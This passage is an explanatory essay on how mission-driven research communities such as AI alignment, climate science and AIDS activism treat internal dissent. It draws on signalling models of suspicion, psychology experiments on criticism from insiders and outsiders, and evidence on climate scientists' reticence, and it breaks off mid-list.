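# How mission-driven research communities treat internal dissent and pessimism

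## Mission-driven research and the kinds of dissent within it

A mission-driven research community is a group of researchers and allied activists who share both a subject of study and a practical goal, such as preventing a catastrophe. Examples include AI alignment, climate science and the AIDS treatment movement of the 1980s and 1990s. Internal dissent occurs when members criticise the community's claims, strategy or institutions while still wanting it to succeed. Pessimists go further and say that the community will probably not reach its goal, or that its main approach will probably fail. Communities tend to discourage both dissent and pessimism, for both good and bad reasons.

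All science has a goal, which the American sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) as extending certified knowledge. A mission adds a second goal, and research can achieve the first without achieving the second. A number theorist who refutes her own favourite conjecture has done what her field aims to do. An AIDS researcher who shows rigorously that a drug does not work has also extended certified knowledge, but the patients waiting for the drug are no better off. Research is mission-driven to varying degrees, and people in the same department can disagree about whether they have joined a cause or taken a job.

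### Three fields

AI alignment, a part of AI safety, is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Its members want to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. They work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and many arrived through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. The companies pay their own safety staff. Outside the companies, the largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient's AI safety commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The second largest, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million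 in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The field's best-funded political opponent has been Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can take donations of any size). It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it aimed to discourage AI regulation, as Hashim and Irwin recount in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Alignment researchers at OpenAI therefore worked for a company whose president was helping to fund their field's political opponents. Safety advocates have since built their own super PACs, and in November 2026 most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost their races, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

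Climate science fits the definition less neatly. Many of its atmospheric physicists, oceanographers, glaciologists and climate modelers would say they want to understand the climate and leave saving it to others. The mission comes from what governments do with the work. Since 1988 researchers have volunteered to write assessments for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, and in 2015 governments agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2 °C. Many climate scientists share that aim and say so. Governments also pay for most of the research, so elections can affect its funding. Climate science has faced opposition for longer than AI safety has, from fossil fuel companies and allied think tanks, some of which spent decades manufacturing doubt about well-supported findings.

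In the AIDS treatment movement, patients mattered at least as much as scientists. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, a history of the period, counts grassroots activists, health educators, journalists and service providers among the movement's members. He describes how they taught themselves virology and immunology, ran underground drug trials and argued with researchers over the design of the official ones. The best-known group, ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), formed in New York in 1987, partly in anger at the price of the early HIV drug AZT. It wanted drugs that would prevent or treat most AIDS-related conditions, and it wanted them quickly. It fought prejudice, drug companies' pricing and what it saw as sluggish federal agencies, but those companies and agencies were also the only ones likely to find a treatment. Epstein contrasts this with antinuclear activists, who can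 treat nuclear engineers as the enemy without hurting their cause. Taxpayers covered most of the research costs, according to ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989). ACT UP itself had much less money. According to the New York Public Library, which holds its records, the group had a table of T-shirts and mugs at meetings and asked for $3 a head towards the rent. The library's files also cover a December 1989 art auction co-chaired by David Hockney and Annie Leibovitz.

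### What a member may dispute

Someone who shares the goal can still object to a factual claim, a strategy, the conduct of an institution, or the community's prospect of success. One example of each:

- A climate scientist thinks that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air will warm the planet less than most of her colleagues expect.
- ACT UP argued in 1989 that federal research put too much into drugs against HIV itself and too little into the opportunistic infections, the ones that take hold as immunity fails, of which patients were dying.
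- OpenAI staff objected to Brockman's funding of Leading the Future, and according to Hashim and Irwin the backlash led him to pull a $25 million donation.
- A malaria researcher in the 1960s doubts that the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate the disease will ever finish. (The organisation gave the campaign up in 1969.)

These objections are logically independent. A person can accept every finding in the field and think its strategy foolish, or think the strategy is the best one available and still expect it to fail. In practice, both speakers and listeners mix them together. When ACT UP complained that three years and half a billion dollars had not yielded a single drug for wide use, it was attacking both the federal programme's management and its research priorities.

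Disagreements about facts, strategy, conduct and the chances of success are worth distinguishing because they go wrong in different ways. Factual disagreements can be addressed by collecting more data. Disagreements about strategy are harder to resolve because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. Complaints about conduct name people, often people who employ others. Pessimists also face the problem that the decisive evidence arrives only at the end, when it is of little use. Until then, they are telling colleagues that a project they have given ten years to will probably fail.

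### Who is listening

A researcher can raise the same objection privately with a friend over lunch, internally at a community meeting, or publicly in a newspaper. The consequences for the researcher tend to be more serious with each wider audience.

A friend who hears a doubt knows the speaker, can ask what she meant, and will probably forget the remark. An internal audience includes people who hire, award grants and review papers, but it also shares the speaker's goal, which helps. According to the New York Public Library's guide to the ACT UP New York records, a working group planned each demonstration and the general meeting, "the floor", approved it in advance. A member who disliked a plan could therefore say so in front of people who wanted the same thing. A public audience includes opponents, who can quote a sentence out of context, and the speaker cannot take it back.

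Psychologists have tested the last of these steps. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments on people who made the same kind of criticism of their own group either to fellow members or to outsiders. Those who criticised it to outsiders aroused more negative feelings, got lower personality ratings, and seemed to listeners to be doing the group more damage. *Keeping it to ourselves* (Elder, Sutton and Douglas, 2005) likewise found that people thought less of members who criticised their group to an outside audience.

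In Hornsey's third experiment, members with a moderate attachment to the group agreed less with a critic when she voiced her criticism to outsiders than when she kept it in-house, and they felt less friendly towards her. Strongly attached members agreed with her just as much either way, and felt friendlier towards her when she went outside. If that result holds up, the most committed people in a field may not be the ones who punish a public critic. But this is a single experiment, and people in a laboratory have no grants or careers that depend on what the critic said.

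The boundary between internal and public dissent is less clear in some fields than in others. Much of the argument about AI alignment takes place on web forums that anyone can read. Journalists and lobbyists can find a post written for two hundred colleagues, so a member who wants to address other members may have to address the public as well.

### Dissent and manufactured doubt

Opponents of a mission also criticise it, and some don't care whether their criticism is true, because doubt causes delay either way. Internal dissenters differ from them in wanting the community to do better at its goal.

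Listeners cannot see a critic's motives. "The models have not been tested well enough" could come from a modeller who wants better models or from a lobbyist who opposes a carbon tax. Sincere criticism can also help the other side, whatever the critic intends, because a lobbyist would rather quote a climate scientist, who is more credible. Members therefore have some reason to be suspicious of criticism, since a larger share of it is insincere in a field with rich opponents.

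People usually accept criticism of their group from a fellow member that they would resent from an outsider, a pattern the psychologist Matthew Hornsey calls the intergroup sensitivity effect. He found it among Australians, Queenslanders, Muslims and university students, according to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004). Expertise did not make outsiders' criticism more welcome. Foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for years met as much defensiveness as foreigners who had never been there.

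Critics from inside a group can lose their advantage over outside critics when the group is under threat. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which people who felt their group was threatened were no more persuaded by an inside critic than by an outside one. The results suggest this was because they suspected the inside critic's motives. If research communities behave the same way, a field will find it hardest to hear from internal dissenters when its opponents are most active, even though those dissenters are best placed to identify its problems.

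### Exit, voice and loyalty

A member who is unhappy with a mission-driven research community can leave, or stay and try to change it by speaking up. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book on how people respond to failing firms, organisations and states. Exit can signal a problem, since an organisation that keeps losing people has some reason to ask why. Speaking up lets the member explain what the problem is, but *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Tufts University's short guide to the book, notes that it is often more stressful and demanding than leaving.

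Exit and voice interfere with each other. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality leave first, and take their complaints with them. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that keeps a dissatisfied member from leaving at once. It can help the organisation by keeping critics there long enough to speak up, but it can also keep them quiet.

A mission complicates loyalty, because a member may be loyal to the goal, the organisation, or both. Hirschman's shopper has no further stake in a brand after switching to another, but someone who leaves an AIDS group still needs the treatment. In 1992, members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data committee left to found the Treatment Action Group because they had given up on the organisation, but they remained committed to the cause. Those left behind may find that distinction hard to appreciate, particularly if they think the cause needs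 a united front.

### Organised scepticism, and its limits

Professional norms give researchers a further reason to speak up. Merton listed four norms that scientists hold binding on one another. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in his special sense, makes findings common property. Disinterestedness depends less on pure motives than on scrutiny by fellow experts, which discourages cheating. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement and to test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions treat as sacred. Merton called this last norm an institutional mandate as well as a methodological one, so scientists are expected to question beliefs whatever their temperament.

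Merton was thinking of conflicts between science and outside powers such as churches, business interests and totalitarian states. In a mission-driven community, the conflict occurs within individual members, who are supposed to both doubt the cause and fight for it. Merton's closest example comes from the First World War. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a patriotic manifesto, and soon German, French and English researchers were accusing one another of bias, incompetence and dishonesty. Merton took some comfort from this, arguing that anyone who accuses an enemy of national bias admits that science should have none. That seems generous, because the accuser may honour universalism in principle but still has a reason to ignore the enemy's work.

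Urgency produces a milder version of the same strain. Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations because it thinks AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute went through twelve days after the first conversation. The speed may well be worth it if the forecast is right, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to reject a grant.

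Without enough scepticism, a community with a mission keeps its errors, because the people who notice them have a reason to stay quiet. ACT UP's agenda gives an example of an error that needed a rude critic. Doctors in private practice had made it standard to give AIDS patients drugs that prevent a deadly pneumonia, while federal trials still denied those drugs to their participants. This was bad for the patients, and ACT UP argued that it was also bad for the data.

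A community needs some agreement before it can act, and politics is only part of what makes agreement difficult. Epstein takes up the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that scientists judge whether an experiment was competent by whether it gave the right result, but know the right result only from competent experiments. Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this, because someone can always say that the repeat differed in some way that matters. At some point, people have to trust a colleague or a finding in order to proceed.

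Campaigners need to agree closely on what they ask for. In August 1989 fifteen AIDS organisations brought a joint statement to an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. They asked for a "parallel track" that would give experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial, while the trials went on. The committee ratified the statement in its recommendations, and fifteen separate proposals would probably have been less effective.

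Still, the fifteen organisations only had to agree on a request, not on everything about AIDS. People can sign a statement, or lose a floor vote, and continue to think the strategy behind it is mistaken. Conflict arises when they want to say so in public before the regulator has decided. Their colleagues will tell them there is no time for this argument now. Sometimes that is true, but a shortage of time also makes it harder to recover from a mistaken strategy.

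## How criticism comes to be read as disloyalty

When a member criticises the cause in public, her colleagues may decide that she is wrong, that she has picked a bad moment, or that she was never really on their side. The economist Glenn Loury explained in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) how reasonable people reach the last conclusion, and why it can become more accurate as more people believe it.

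### An inference about motives

Anyone who advises a group may be trying to steer it towards their own ends, so listeners ask both whether a claim is true and what sort of person would make it. Loury thinks this is a sensible defence. Unwelcome news is easier to accept from someone who shares our values, because even if she is manipulating us, she is doing so for ends we would endorse.

Things go wrong once a group starts punishing certain statements. Loury's argument has three steps:

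1. The people most faithful to the group's values are, by and large, also the ones who most want to stay in good standing with it.
2. The group shuns people who say things that offend its values.
3. Someone who says the offensive thing anyway therefore probably cares less about good standing, and is less likely to be faithful.

Loyal members who have doubts can foresee this suspicion, so they keep quiet. That leaves mostly disloyal people to make the offensive statement, which gives listeners better grounds for suspecting anyone who makes it. Loury calls this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by behaving differently while everyone else behaves the same. Declaring one's loyalty doesn't help. People now hear "some of my best friends are..." as a warning that a bigoted remark is coming, because the disclaimer shows that the speaker knows how the remark will sound.

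Loury's main example comes from the 1980s, when American students demanded that universities sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. Some college presidents hated apartheid but doubted that selling would do any good. Loury argues that the presidents who cared most about racism were also the most worried about looking like obstructionists, so they gave in early. Those who held out were increasingly people with no record of caring about racism, and resistance became a fairly reliable sign of indifference. Universities then made their decisions without examining closely what selling would achieve. Loury does not argue that the policy was bad. He also names prominent liberals who opposed it openly, and he has no count of presidents on either side, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

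A second case comes from sociology. In the 1970s James Coleman, whose earlier work had helped make the case for integrated schools, reported that city-wide busing to desegregate schools was driving white families away. Loury recounts that in 1976 the president of the American Sociological Association and several prominent members tried to have Coleman censured. When he presented the work at the association's meeting, posters with his name and swastikas covered the wall behind him. Opponents of desegregation liked his finding, and some of his colleagues evidently took that as a sign that he shared their views.

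### The arithmetic of suspicion

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, 900 of them loyal and 100 hostile. One in five loyal members voices a certain criticism, and so do four in five hostile ones. That makes 180 loyal critics and 80 hostile critics. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that any one critic is hostile:

P(hostile | critic) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

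A listener who knows these figures should raise the probability that a member is hostile from 10% to 31% when she hears that member's criticism, even though more than two-thirds of the critics are loyal. Now suppose half the loyal critics fall silent because they dislike being under suspicion. The hostile critics don't mind suspicion, so they now make up 80 of the 170 critics, and the probability rises to 47%. If half of the remaining loyal critics also fall silent, it rises to 64%, although nobody has changed their mind and no new hostile members have joined.

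A loyal member who keeps quiet protects her own reputation at the expense of anyone who shares her doubt and admits it. In *Self-Censorship*, the recent book edition of his essay, Loury asks as many people as possible to be braver. He needs many of them because one person makes almost no difference. When the probability that an open critic is disloyal is 0.47, it stays at 0.47 to two decimal places if one silent loyal critic speaks up, and returns to 0.31 only if all ninety do.

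The result depends heavily on how many members are hostile. If 20 in the thousand are hostile instead of 100, and the original rates of criticism still apply, the probability that a critic is hostile is only about 0.08. Few research groups contain many saboteurs, so members who suspect a colleague of being one are probably overestimating the odds. An open web forum may have a larger share of hostile members, since anyone can post there. The content of the criticism also matters. Friends and enemies are about equally likely to point out a mislabelled axis, so that kind of criticism is little evidence of loyalty or disloyalty.

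### Why being right may not help

*Political Correctness*, by the economist Stephen Morris (2001), turns Loury's argument into a mathematical game in which critics don't fully recover their standing even after events prove them right.

An adviser receives evidence about whether the world is in state 0 or state 1 and reports it to a decision maker. The evidence is usually right. A "good" adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a "bad" one wants him to believe 1 whatever the evidence, and he cannot tell which kind he has. After acting on the report, he learns the truth, revises his opinion of the adviser, and consults her on a second question. In climate science, 1 might be the claim that the planet will warm less than most researchers expect, and a bad adviser would be someone who makes that claim regardless of the evidence.

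Bad advisers report 1 more often than good ones, so anyone who reports 1 loses trust. Take an adviser whom the decision maker thinks 90% likely to be good, with evidence that is right three times in four, and assume that bad advisers always report 1. Morris's formulas then give these results:

| Her report | The truth | Probability that she is good, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87% |
| 1 | 0 | 69% |
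| 0 | either | 100% |

An honest adviser who reports 1 and turns out to be right still ends up less trusted than she began. If she had reported 0, no one would have doubted her honesty, even if she was wrong.

The good adviser in this model cares about her reputation only because she wants the decision maker to listen next time. But if the second question matters enough more than the first, she has a reason to report 0 when her evidence points to 1. The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating a private view in public like this "preference falsification". The decision maker can foresee the misreporting, so he learns little from a 0. In the extreme case he learns nothing from any report, and the adviser's caution doesn't improve her reputation either.

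Morris can guarantee this collapse only when the present decision is minor compared with later ones. Researchers who stay quiet to preserve their influence are therefore assuming that the important decisions will come later, which is an odd assumption for anyone who says the next few years are decisive. The evidence also has to be soft, meaning that the adviser cannot prove what she saw. A researcher's feeling, after ten years in a field, that its main approach will fail is very soft evidence, while a dataset is fairly hard. Finally, the bias has to run in a known direction. In the simplest version of the model, good advisers could report honestly if bad advisers pushed in opposite directions. A field whose opponents all want the same thing lacks that protection.

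Judging speakers by what they say also has benefits. Bad advisers may tone down their advice to look good, and the decision maker may learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of information, depending on the model's parameters. Concern for reputation can also lead people to criticize openly. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) found conditions under which unbiased experts take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations.

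### How people receive criticism in experiments

Loury and Morris assume that listeners interpret criticism according to the critic's presumed motives, and psychologists have found good evidence for this. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, had Australians read scripts in which either a fellow Australian or a foreigner praised or criticised the country. Participants accepted criticism more readily from the fellow Australian, a pattern called the intergroup sensitivity effect. In a further experiment, the researchers traced the effect to a belief that insiders' criticism is more legitimate and more constructive.

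In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre measured behavior rather than ratings. They showed 118 University of Wyoming students a comment complaining that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity, attributed either to a fellow student or to someone at a rival university in Colorado. The students had five minutes to write a reply and solve anagrams. Those who thought the critic was an outsider spent 129 seconds on the reply, against 90 for the others, and solved 3.7 anagrams instead of 5.2. The two groups disagreed with the comment about equally, but 21% of the replies to the outsider attacked the critic personally, compared with 3% of the replies to the insider.

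In a second experiment, 153 German students read a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant. On a seven-point scale, they rated the motives behind it at 3.9 when it came from a European and 2.5 when it came from an American. In a third, Wyoming students earned a lottery ticket for each anagram they solved, and the difference in writing time shrank to nine seconds, which could easily be chance. Perhaps people defend their group most energetically when they have little to lose by it.

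It isn't clear that people who take criticism worse from outsiders than from members are defending their group. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judged most of the classic studies of this effect too small, so they ran a larger, preregistered one. The effect held up, but it was even bigger among bystanders from a third group, who had nothing to defend. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, likewise found that people follow a general rule that you should criticise only your own side. They told 808 Dutch adults about a man in Gouda who put up a poster blaming either the Dutch or refugees for the country's problems with receiving refugees. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 3.75 when a man with a Dutch name blamed the Dutch, and 2.96 when he blamed refugees. When the man had a Middle Eastern name, readers agreed slightly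 more if he blamed refugees (3.21) than if he blamed the Dutch (2.92).

Insiders seem to get a better hearing than other critics, but only if they keep looking like insiders, so this evidence counts less against Loury than it first appears to. *Responses to Within-Group Criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell, 2007) compared critics who had previously kept to a group's norms with critics who had broken them. People judged the norm-breakers more harshly for criticising, which Tarrant and Campbell attribute partly to how strongly each critic seemed to identify with the group. A researcher who has already broken her field's norms is therefore at a disadvantage when she criticises it, whatever the merits of her criticism.

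The audience also affects how a group receives criticism. In one experiment by Elder and colleagues, insiders had their usual advantage over outsiders when they criticised the group in private, but not when they spoke to a large public audience. Loury's explanation is that a group can dismiss an opponent as ignorant or malicious but can't do the same to one of its own members, so it has a reason to punish members who criticise it in public, even if nobody doubts their loyalty.

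The Dutch study found no such effect of setting. Its readers reacted the same way whether the poster hung in the window of a house or a community centre, but this is a weak test because passers-by can read a poster in either window. Most of these experiments also asked students or survey panels about a nationality or a university, with no career at stake.

### Dissent from the most committed

Loury's first step, the assumption that the most faithful members are also the most anxious to keep their good standing, is the easiest to dispute. The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed a different view in 2008, the normative conflict model. In this model, members who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but when they believe a norm is harming the group, they may speak against it because they care, and put up with the disapproval. Members with weaker ties who notice the same harm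 have less reason to object, so they go along with the norm to avoid trouble, or drift away. Packer and Alison Chasteen tested the idea on students in 2010 and found that those who identified strongly with their group were more willing to dissent when they thought about harm to the group than when they thought about harm to individuals.

Packer's model can change the result of the Bayesian example. If half of the 900 loyal members voice the criticism instead of a fifth, there are 450 loyal critics to 80 hostile ones, and the probability that a critic is hostile is 0.15, only slightly above its starting value. If loyal members criticise as often as hostile ones do, criticism is no evidence either way about loyalty. Loury partly concedes the point, citing Hirschman's idea that someone who accepts punishment for what she believes is the group's good may be showing true loyalty.

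Inferring disloyalty from criticism can therefore be right in one community and wrong in another, depending on what committed members do there. How those members react to criticism also matters, and there is no good reason to expect the same reaction in every field. Hornsey and colleagues found that strongly attached members were friendlier to a critic who had gone to outsiders, which fits Packer's account. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, however, reported that the reviewers who reacted worst to their critique of effective altruism's ideas were those who identified with the movement.

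### Suppression with good intentions

Loury was mainly interested in why people silence themselves, but three decades later he and 38 others published a paper about people who silence others. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) argues that scientists do much of the censoring of science, usually to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. It defines censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality, which includes informal pressure such as ostracism as well as bans and retractions.

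There is better evidence that pressure exists than that it is well meant. In a national survey of American faculty, 34% said that peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. In a survey of 468 American psychology professors, those who believed a taboo conclusion was true censored themselves more than those who did not. If that is typical, published debate makes such conclusions look less popular among experts than they are, much as Loury would predict.

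Clark and colleagues base their account of motives partly on a database of 486 attempts to punish scholars for their teaching or research between 2000 and June 2023. In 64 of these, scholars had targeted a peer's scholarship, and nearly all of the 64 involved concerns about harm. The database belongs to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation that employs three of the authors. The larger problem is that a stated concern for others is weak evidence of a real one, because someone whose own reputation was threatened by a paper would also say that it will hurt people.

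The paper is more cautious than its title. Its authors admit that censorship is hard to tell apart from ordinary rejection, and that scientists whose work deserved rejection may wrongly believe it was censored. They think it may be reasonable to weigh harms before publishing work that raises the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, but disagree about where to draw the line.

Darlow and Gray published an objection in the same journal, and some of the original authors replied in 2024 with *Censorship Is Exclusion*. One of them, Musa al-Gharbi, says the objection justifies censorship by its good ends, which is what the paper was about. This may be fair, but he is a party to the dispute, and his description treats an opponent's argument as a symptom of the problem. Loury described the same habit in listeners who respond to an argument by asking what type of person would make it.

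In a mission-driven field, anyone who wants to quiet a critic can always justify it by pointing to the people the mission is supposed to protect, even though the critic is sometimes trying to protect the same people.

### Callen and Berkowitz

In November 1982 the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper, published "We Know Who We Are", an article by Michael Callen and Richard Berkowitz, two gay men with AIDS. Its subtitle declared war on promiscuity. No one yet knew what caused AIDS, but their doctor, Joseph Sonnabend, suspected that repeated infections with common germs wore down the immune system. Callen and Berkowitz therefore argued that men with many sexual partners were making themselves ill and had to stop.

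Many readers were furious. Gay liberation had won some sexual freedom from the police, psychiatrists and churches, and now two gay men seemed to want to give it up. Critics accused them of betraying the movement and hating themselves. The writer Charles Jurrist replied in the same newspaper with "In Defense of Promiscuity".

Loury uses the term "natural cover" for the protection some speakers get from who they are, because listeners do not presume that they mean harm. Callen and Berkowitz had about as much of it as anyone could, because they were gay and ill and wrote openly about their own sexual histories. Epstein describes credibility as partly the capacity of claimants to present themselves as "the sort of people who can voice the truth", and few people could do so better on this subject. But the article's central demand was that gay men stop having so much sex, and hostile religious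 conservatives had been telling them that for years.

Their opponents were right to doubt the theory. AIDS is caused by a single virus, HIV, which a person can catch from one partner. French researchers reported isolating it in May 1983, but Callen continued for years to doubt that HIV was the whole explanation. Still, men who cut down on partners while scientists were working this out did lower their risk.

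That same month Callen and Berkowitz published *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic*, a forty-page booklet written with Sonnabend's advice. It explained the risks of sexual acts one by one and recommended condoms. They were still worried about the same thing, but now they said so in a guide to help gay men go on having sex, which hardly anyone who despised gay men would have written. The booklet relied on the same mistaken theory as the article, but its advice about condoms was sound because condoms block HIV as well as the germs Sonnabend suspected.

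## How fear of opponents shapes what scientists say about climate

Organised opponents make it riskier for climate scientists to be candid. In most fields, a researcher who admits a flaw in her model is giving her colleagues useful information. A climate scientist who admits that her model handles clouds badly is also giving lobbyists a sentence to quote, even against people who have never used the model. Lobbyists will just as readily quote a forecast of disaster that didn't come true. A researcher who wants to avoid both embarrassments will hide her doubts, which makes the field sound surer than it is, and avoid alarming forecasts, which makes the danger sound smaller than she thinks it is. Climate scientists have accused one another of both faults.

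### What opponents punish

The climatologist Stephen Schneider once described a conflict scientists face between being effective and being honest, and concluded, "I hope that means being both." In the same passage, he wrote that scientists who want public support have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts, a line critics have quoted for years as a confession. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) prints the whole passage.

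NASA was publicly ridiculed for a warning that did not come true. In early 1992 its scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a sign of coming ozone loss, above the Arctic, and they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. But the late winter was warm, so the cloud particles on which much of the destruction takes place did not form, and no hole opened. *The Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another federal agency implied that it was Chicken Little research. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too mild.

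Three years later the fossil fuel industry attacked Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attributed global warming to human activity. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of the panel's reports, told Brysse that the attacks on Santer had made later authors more cautious. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many climate scenarios the scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures they published. These are two men's impressions, but both had worked among the people they described. The attacks have continued, with the leak of climate scientists' emails in 2009 and the US Energy Department's sceptical climate report in 2025.

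### Scientific reticence

James Hansen's *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) begins with a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to identify glaciologists who agreed with him in public: "Name one!" He couldn't, although glaciologists had seemed to him deeply worried about the ice sheets in conversation and by email, and he called their public silence "scientific reticence".

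Hansen thought he knew why scientists were cautious. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that cautious scientists also did better at getting grants. After Hansen's own group published a paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund its research and criticized specific parts of the paper. In these accounts the penalties come from colleagues and a government funder, not from oil companies.

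His main target was the sea-level forecast in the IPCC's 2007 report. The panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm this century, and explained that it had left out any future speeding-up of the ice sheets' flow into the sea. Hansen feared that the public would take 59 cm as the worst case. He offered an alternative calculation: suppose that the ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount doubles every decade. By 2095 they have added

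1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 256 = 511 cm

or about five metres, half of it in the last ten years. He admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. Early measurements are not much help, because by 2025 his formula gives 3 cm and a steady rate gives 2.

In the years just after the 2007 report, other scientists' estimates of sea level rise ran as high as two metres, far above the panel's range but less than half of Hansen's figure. This shows a weakness in his argument, because a glaciologist who would not endorse him in public may have been afraid to speak, or may have been worried about the ice sheets and still thought five metres was too much. Hansen conceded that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

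### Forecasts and outcomes

Comparisons of old forecasts with what happened are better evidence than guesses about motives. Brysse and colleagues collected several such comparisons and called the tendency they found "erring on the side of least drama".

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and sea level | IPCC report of 1990 | Both rose less than forecast |
| Sea level | Under 2 mm a year (IPCC, 2001) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
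| Global temperature | IPCC range of 2001 | 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Models in the IPCC report of 2007 | Shrank faster than in any of the models |
| Arctic ozone, spring 1992 | Possible ozone hole (NASA) | No hole |

They found little bias either way in the IPCC's hurricane projections. The IPCC expected the strongest storms to become more intense, and in 2010 a group of ten experts with a wide range of opinions reached a similar, slightly weaker conclusion. None of the IPCC's projections up to then had allowed for the release of carbon from permafrost, which would add to the warming. These frozen soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

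The underestimates are mostly about ice and the sea, and they are not independent. Sea level rose faster than expected partly because Greenland and Antarctica lost more ice than expected. Some of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite also rely on the same data. The forecasts did well on global temperature, which climate scientists have studied most.

Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists admire restraint and demand more evidence for a startling claim than for a dull one, so they do not put most of the blame on opponents. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry was paying people to deny it. On their account, fear of attack pushes climate scientists further toward the restraint they already favor. The timing of the forecasts does little to separate the two causes.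 The 1990 report, whose forecast was too high, appeared before the attacks on Santer, but one early report is weak evidence, and forecasters learned a good deal about the climate in the following years.

On RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt called the examples "weak tea" as evidence of a bias against drama. He thought they showed that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate. He also pointed out that plenty of researchers make dramatic forecasts. Some had predicted the imminent loss of the Arctic's summer sea ice by extending a curve with no physics behind it, and Schmidt had criticised them for that. He added that the reticence thesis is hard to debunk, since reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent. A commenter who signed himself Stefan replied that the dramatic forecasters were exceptions, and that a scientist who takes a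 bold position risks ridicule from colleagues as well as attacks in public.

Schmidt's objection is stronger against fear as the motive than against the pattern of underestimation. If scientists leave out a process because they can't calculate it, and that process can only raise sea level, their total will be too low whether or not they are afraid.

### Speaking with one voice

Large assessments such as the IPCC's also put pressure on scientists to report only what they can agree on. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article by some of the researchers behind the least-drama thesis, gives an example. Most experts in it think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, but not everyone accepts 100, so the group reports 1 to 10.

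A reader who has to plan for the outcome has lost the information that matters most, even though nobody in this example has lied or changed her mind. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the majority is right and the answer is about 5, and a 10% chance that the answer is 100. The average is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, which is outside the range in the report.

Opponents treat disagreement among climate scientists as a weakness. Many scientists worry that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Some also fear that sympathetic officials will find it hard to act on a muddled message. These scientists therefore look for common ground, and may leave out colleagues whose views cause trouble.

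Something like this happened over West Antarctica in the 2007 report. The authors knew that the ice was changing faster than their models allowed. According to Brysse and colleagues, they had at least four options:

1. use the models anyway and attach warnings;
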